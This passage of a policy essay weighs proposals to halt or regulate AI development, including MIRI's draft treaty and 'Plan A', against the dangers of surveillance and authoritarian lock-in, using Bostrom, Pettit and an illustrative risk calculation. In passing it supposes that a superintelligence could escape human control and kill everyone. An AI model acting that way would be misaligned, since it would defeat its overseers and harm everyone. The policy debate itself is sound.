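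Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and far too expensive to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may act before the defenses are ready. This is a fair reply about weapons, but it isn't a reason not to build defenses alongside a halt. A country with good defenses would have less reason to panic if home computers ever became dangerous.

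### Naam and Krier on Plan A

When Plan A appeared in 2026, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam said its restrictions violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Naam granted that the plan was meant to prevent authoritarianism, but called its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and said the twentieth century was full of such good intentions. He favors outside audits of AI companies and more work on safety, within a society that stays decentralized and private. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very fast, escape control and plausibly turn against people.

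Mowshowitz answers that free countries already tolerate worse intrusions, from income-tax reporting to the drug war, without becoming dictatorships. This shows that a democracy can survive a good deal of intrusion, but not that adding more would be harmless. His stronger reply is that Naam describes the society he wants to keep without explaining how it would survive AIs that outperform people at everything.

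Scott Alexander has encountered the dictatorship charge against milder proposals. On Astral Codex Ten he repeats an anecdote, whose source he could no longer find, about a Washington insider who found Silicon Valley enraging to work with. When the insider suggested an obvious regulatory framework, the technology people would declare that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. The anecdote is a good warning against saying the same about chip factories, which governments can regulate much like other factories, but it has little bearing on home computers.

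Séb Krier, who works on policy for advanced AI at Google DeepMind and so has a stake in the matter, argues that the machinery of the state enabled most of the horrors of the past, and commerce far fewer, yet Plan A focuses mainly on the risk of companies gathering power. He says its inspections are designed to detect a government that cheats on the deal, not to stop one from abusing its own people. The AI Futures Project reproduces his criticism in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026).

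The same is largely true of MIRI's draft. Its inspectors look for hidden chips and forbidden training. The draft protects whistleblowers who report violations of the agreement or activities that risk human extinction. An official who revealed that inspectors were passing a dissident's files to the police would be protected only if the inspectors had also broken one of the agreement's rules, such as the duty to keep information confidential.

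The AI Futures Project replied that the American government already has these powers. The president can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act of 1950 or block a model with export controls, and officials can see into data centers if they want to. Taps on data-center traffic would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington can already see. In the discussion afterward, one of the plan's authors conceded that Plan A involves governments more deeply in AI, and that this is a real downside for anyone who expects them to use the role badly. Another reader objected that using the existing powers uses up a president's political capital and that the government may lose in court.

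### The plan next door

One commenter on a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan turned this distrust into a general argument. For any plan that handles the danger of AI without concentrating power, the commenter argued, there is an otherwise identical plan that gives the power to the people carrying it out. Those people would be better off with the second plan, so they will choose it. One such pair is Plan A and Plan A without its promise not to store users' conversations. The commenter thought that only a full shutdown avoided this problem.

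As stated, this argument would also imply that democracies don't last. Any constitution could be changed to remove elections, and the people in office would often prefer that. Yet many countries have kept voting for a century or more, because judges, rival parties, newspapers and soldiers who refuse orders make the change difficult. The argument therefore has to assume that nobody outside the group could make it difficult to drop the safeguards. The commenter accepted that an alert public could, in theory, insist on them, but was very pessimistic that it would.

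Whether outsiders could do so depends on the plan. One of Plan A's authors argued that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, is much less bad than one dictator. Another participant suggested that AI companies in different countries would compete on privacy, since Plan A would make them share their research and leave them little else to compete on. The participant added that European governments that wanted to process state secrets on these services would demand audits to keep other countries from listening. The critic who had started the discussion doubted that foreign citizens would get the same protection, and disliked having to choose between the regulators of Europe, China and the United States.

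The argument also partly applies to a halt, which could end up binding everyone except the two governments in charge. Under MIRI's draft, Washington and Beijing would receive everything the technical body learned. Each would have a strong reason to expose the other's secret project, but not one they ran together. Such a joint project seems unlikely between rivals, but it is the case in which the draft would protect the rest of the world least.

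Kokotajlo responded to such objections by asking critics to sketch any plan they had that would stop governments from being authoritarian, and he offered to adopt a better international structure if someone proposed one. The request is fair to make of people who reject Plan A and offer only a hope that things will go well. But it doesn't answer the objection, because some plans are easier to abuse than others. A government that has already installed taps in every data center could quickly switch to a more authoritarian plan, while one without them would first have to pass laws and install equipment, which would give people time to notice.

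### Power that nobody abuses

Some critics would object even if officials kept every promise. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), describes freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree because the kindness could end at any time. After the Snowden disclosures in 2013, the historian Quentin Skinner applied this idea to surveillance. He said that his liberty suffered because somebody could read his emails, whether or not anybody did.

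A person whose computer contains a chip that officials can reprogram would be in a similar position, even if the chip sent no reports and nobody ever changed its rules. Experiments on chilling effects cannot detect this loss because it does not depend on how anyone behaves.

For Pettit, however, a power dominates people only if they cannot control it, through laws they can contest and officials they can remove. Police with a warrant can therefore interfere with people without dominating them. By this test MIRI's draft does poorly outside its two leading countries, whose governments would set the limits for everyone else. The default path does no better, because if a few people controlled a superintelligence, everyone else would live at their mercy, however generous they were. People who hold this view of freedom therefore have reason to fear an uncontrolled race at least as much as an unaccountable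 halt.

### The case for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case for surveillance in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make with ordinary materials, so that millions of people could destroy a city and some of them would.

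Bostrom hypothesizes that continued invention will eventually produce a technology that will very probably devastate civilization unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing forbidden things in private, no authority can solve the most serious problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that almost any act will appeal to somebody. The remedies he considers include restricting the technology, changing who wants to misuse it, much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global government.

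To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones monitored by a computer. If the computer detects something suspicious, an officer watches the feed and may send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom presents this as an example of what might be needed and does not recommend introducing it. He also warns that a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if its builders never intend to use it. As safeguards, he suggests requiring the consent of several independent parties before the system operates and letting each official see only what a task requires.

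A world past the endpoint would closely resemble Bostrom's thought experiment about easy nuclear weapons, with two differences that strengthen his case for surveillance. Someone could train a superintelligence without meaning any harm, and one might be enough to kill everybody. The weakness of his case is that it depends on the black ball being real. Bostrom admits this when he says that the reason for surveillance grows with the probability of the hypothesis.

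Matthew Barnett used the essay's freedom tag as a nightmarish picture of where an endless pause could lead. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp found it strange that the essay took the surveillance of billions of people seriously while treating slower technological development as unrealistic. Their criticism supports MIRI's proposal to halt AI development so that surveillance on that scale is never needed.

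The economist Bryan Caplan raised the opposite worry before Bostrom's essay appeared. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), he guessed a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He thought exaggerated fears of doom might be the best excuse for one. He also suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, though most people who compare the two dangers assume the reverse.

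### MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse their agreement. They name centralized AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers as the parts most open to authoritarian abuse. They reply that the default path is much worse. A superintelligence that followed instructions might give its developer unrivaled economic, military or technological power. Under present conditions a private company would probably build it, perhaps with government help and with little public oversight, and one to ten people might control it. A halt would prevent that for as long as it lasted and leave time to build better institutions.

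The reply is strong because it addresses where the tyranny that critics fear is most likely to arise. An inspector who abuses a register of chips has only that register. Many dictators have fallen because police, soldiers or taxpayers refused to cooperate, but a person with an obedient superintelligence might not need any of them.

One of its weaknesses is that the figure of one to ten people is a guess, which assumes that one company gets so far ahead that its rivals don't matter. If several companies in several countries reached superintelligence at about the same time, power would be less concentrated, though most people might still have none.

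Fear of dictatorship also adds little to MIRI's own case for a halt, because MIRI thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, its owners included. If extinction on the default path were 90 percent likely, a human dictatorship could account for at most the remaining 10 percent. The argument matters most to readers who think AI will probably stay under control, and they can accept it without accepting the forecast of extinction.

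Finally, a halt only postpones the question of who controls superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end with a single AI project under global monitoring. The two governments that had run the halt would be in the best position to run the project. That could be much better than leaving it to a company rushing to build superintelligence if the halt had produced strong institutions, but it might not be if the halt had instead left two governments with decades of practice at inspecting everyone else.

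### Does it all depend on forecasts?

Mowshowitz thinks most of this dispute is about whether superintelligence is coming. He respects people who oppose burdensome measures because they don't think it is, and he thinks they should say so plainly. In his view, people who accept that it is coming have to compare Plan A with other bad options rather than with an ordinary future.

He finds the same view in a post by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin saw the two sides as committed to incompatible ideas of how fast AI will progress. He wrote that the critics call Plan A naive about governments but don't think it naive to assume that the arrival of superintelligence will go well, and they don't seem to fear that it will concentrate power. He would join the critics if he were confident that AI was an ordinary technology, but he would move closer to the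 plan if he expected superintelligence in 2030: "it's naive, but every other option is naive squared?" He said he had no idea which was true.

This explains Naam, whose conditions for changing his mind are mostly forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor, but not everyone. One reader of the reply to Krier wrote that they firmly expected superintelligence and opposed Plan A partly for that reason. Krier himself doubts that superintelligence must arrive as a single entity with drives of its own, and says his disagreement isn't about how capable AI will become. The reply argues that his doubts about rapid economic growth show that he doesn't expect superintelligence in the plan's sense.

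The critique of Plan A's data-center inspections is the clearest counterexample, because its author grows more alarmed as people do more of their work through AI. More capable AI makes a halt or slowdown more valuable, but it also makes the system for enforcing it more dangerous in the wrong hands. People who agree about when superintelligence will arrive can still disagree about which effect is larger.

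### Comparing the two dangers

A short inequality shows what that disagreement involves. A halt is worth having if

catastrophe risk removed > w × (lock-in risk with a halt − lock-in risk without one)

where catastrophe means human extinction or something about as bad, and w says how bad lock-in is compared with extinction. A value of 0.5 means half as bad. If a halt makes lock-in less likely, as MIRI believes, the right-hand side is negative and the halt wins even if it removes no catastrophe risk.

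The numbers below are invented. The left column resembles a moderate advocate's view, which is much less pessimistic than MIRI's, and the right column resembles a critic's.

| | Advocate | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk without a halt | 20% | 2% |
| Catastrophe risk with a halt | 8% | 1% |
| Risk removed | 12 points | 1 point |
| Lock-in risk without a halt | 10% | 2% |
| Lock-in risk with a halt | 6% | 8% |
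| Change in lock-in risk | −4 points | +6 points |
| Weight w | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Balance | 12 + 2 = 14 in favor | 1 − 3 = 2 against |

The advocate and the critic reach opposite verdicts, although both think lock-in is half as bad as extinction. With the advocate's catastrophe risks and the critic's lock-in risks, the halt still wins by 9 points. With the critic's catastrophe risks and the advocate's lock-in risks, it wins by 3. On these numbers, a critic has to hold both that catastrophe is unlikely and that a halt makes lock-in more likely. Someone who agrees with Caplan about totalitarianism can also reject the halt by giving lock-in more weight. When w is above 2, the critic's 6 extra points of lock-in outweigh the 12 points of catastrophe that the advocate expects a halt to remove.

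A person as unsure as Buterin could give the advocate's column some probability q and the critic's column the rest. The halt is then worth having if 14q − 2(1 − q) is above zero, meaning q is above 12.5 percent. That threshold is low partly because the sum leaves out the harm a halt does even when nothing goes wrong, such as lost privacy, lost medical progress and lost careers for researchers. If that harm were as bad as 3 points of catastrophe risk, q would have to pass about 31 percent. Mowshowitz, who leans toward the plan, says that the losses in a world without superintelligence are quite real and that he doesn't find it obvious that a halt is worth having as insurance.

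A halt might also fail. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A itself gives a chance of about 48 percent that its deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If a collapse wiped out the benefit, the advocate's 12 points would shrink to about 6. The powers that governments had gained might well survive the collapse, in which case the estimated lock-in risk would not shrink.

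The calculation helps show where people disagree, but it is much less useful for settling the disagreement, because nobody has measured any of these quantities. Many people would also reject the calculation itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a good result, and are not goods to add up. On that view, a government may not search the computers of a million innocent people even if the total comes out positive, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with the organs.

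An advocate of a halt can reply that everyone has a right not to die in somebody else's experiment, so a state that stops a person from building a superintelligence is protecting rights. This argument justifies stopping that person and searching people the state has reason to suspect, but it does not easily justify watching everyone else. A believer in rights could therefore support limits on data centers, and perhaps chips that cannot train large models, but still reject universal monitoring whatever the forecasts. Some hold that even rights can be overridden when the stakes are high enough, and for them the forecasts do matter.

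### Who would end the halt

How much a halt adds to the risk of lock-in depends heavily on how it ends. MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the halt until alignment succeeds, there is broad agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse are in place. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are in the commentary and are not binding. The council would decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in force. All members would meet every three years to review the agreement and could recommend changes, but the council could ignore them.

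A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other members could still sabotage or bomb its facilities afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. So American voters could elect a president who promised to leave, and the president could do so, but the country would lose its AI industry. The drafters argue that these barriers are needed because one country's departure could set off a race. They are right that an agreement would not last if members could leave easily, but the same barriers would also keep a bad agreement in force.

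Under the draft, one stubborn government could keep the halt going forever, as critics fear. If the halt instead lapsed every few years unless both governments renewed it, one reckless government could end it, which is what advocates fear. Negotiators could compromise by setting different terms for different parts of the halt. The ban on giant training runs might be open-ended, because it affects only a few companies, while powers that reach private people, such as the tracking of researchers, might expire without a fresh vote. Congress let the telephone-records program lapse in that way.

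Scher and colleagues mention multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as further safeguards, but say little about how they would work. Buterin offers a useful test for them, arguing that a pause button that stops everyone, including whoever presses it, concentrates much less power than one that lets a few actors cut off people they dislike and exempt themselves. MIRI's limits formally pass this test because they bind the US and Chinese governments, but the more exceptions the technical body granted to governments, the less the limits would meet it in practice.

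Buterin also proposes that the two camps agree on triggers in advance. If enough alarming events, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent, happened within a set time, the critics would become much more open to a slowdown. Otherwise, the advocates would accept that they had been wrong. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would honor it, since developers have crossed earlier red lines with little hesitation. Triggers would be even harder to use for ending a halt. A halt that works prevents the events that would prove it necessary, so after a quiet decade the two sides could still disagree about whether it had been needed.

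Plan A has an end date, which removes some of this difficulty. But it ends with superintelligence being built in 2040, when control over AI would matter most. Governments would then have strong reasons to keep the powers they had gained.

### If home computers catch up first

The hardest case is if the endpoint arrives while the halt is still in force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement may not last long enough. Leaders might then have to weigh the chance that a covert project would build superintelligence against the risks of dropping the agreement and building it themselves. The draft has no procedure for that decision.

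Letting the halt lapse at that point would not restore the situation from before it began, because anyone with a good computer could now try to train a dangerous AI. The great powers would race to train one before their rivals or their own citizens did. Leaders who feared extinction above all would be tempted to monitor homes, and could truthfully say that the danger was now real. Within months, somebody would have to make the choice Matthew Barnett described, between a police state and a failed pause.

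A treaty could forbid any monitoring of home computers, so that if the halt could no longer be enforced without it, governments would have to review the halt and could not extend it into people's houses. Critics would get a promise that MIRI's present draft lacks. The drawback for advocates is that everyone would know roughly when the halt was going to end, and some people would prepare for it. The promise would also be only as strong as the procedure for changing it. Two frightened governments could amend MIRI's draft in a day, whereas amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

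Building a monitoring system early, just in case, raises Bostrom's problem of the key, because it creates the means of abuse years before the government needs the system, but a government that waits will build it in a panic, with few safeguards. Chips that cannot train large models avoid most of this dilemma, as long as officials cannot change the chips' rules after the sale. But governments would have to require these chips while home computers were still harmless and most buyers saw no reason for the restriction.
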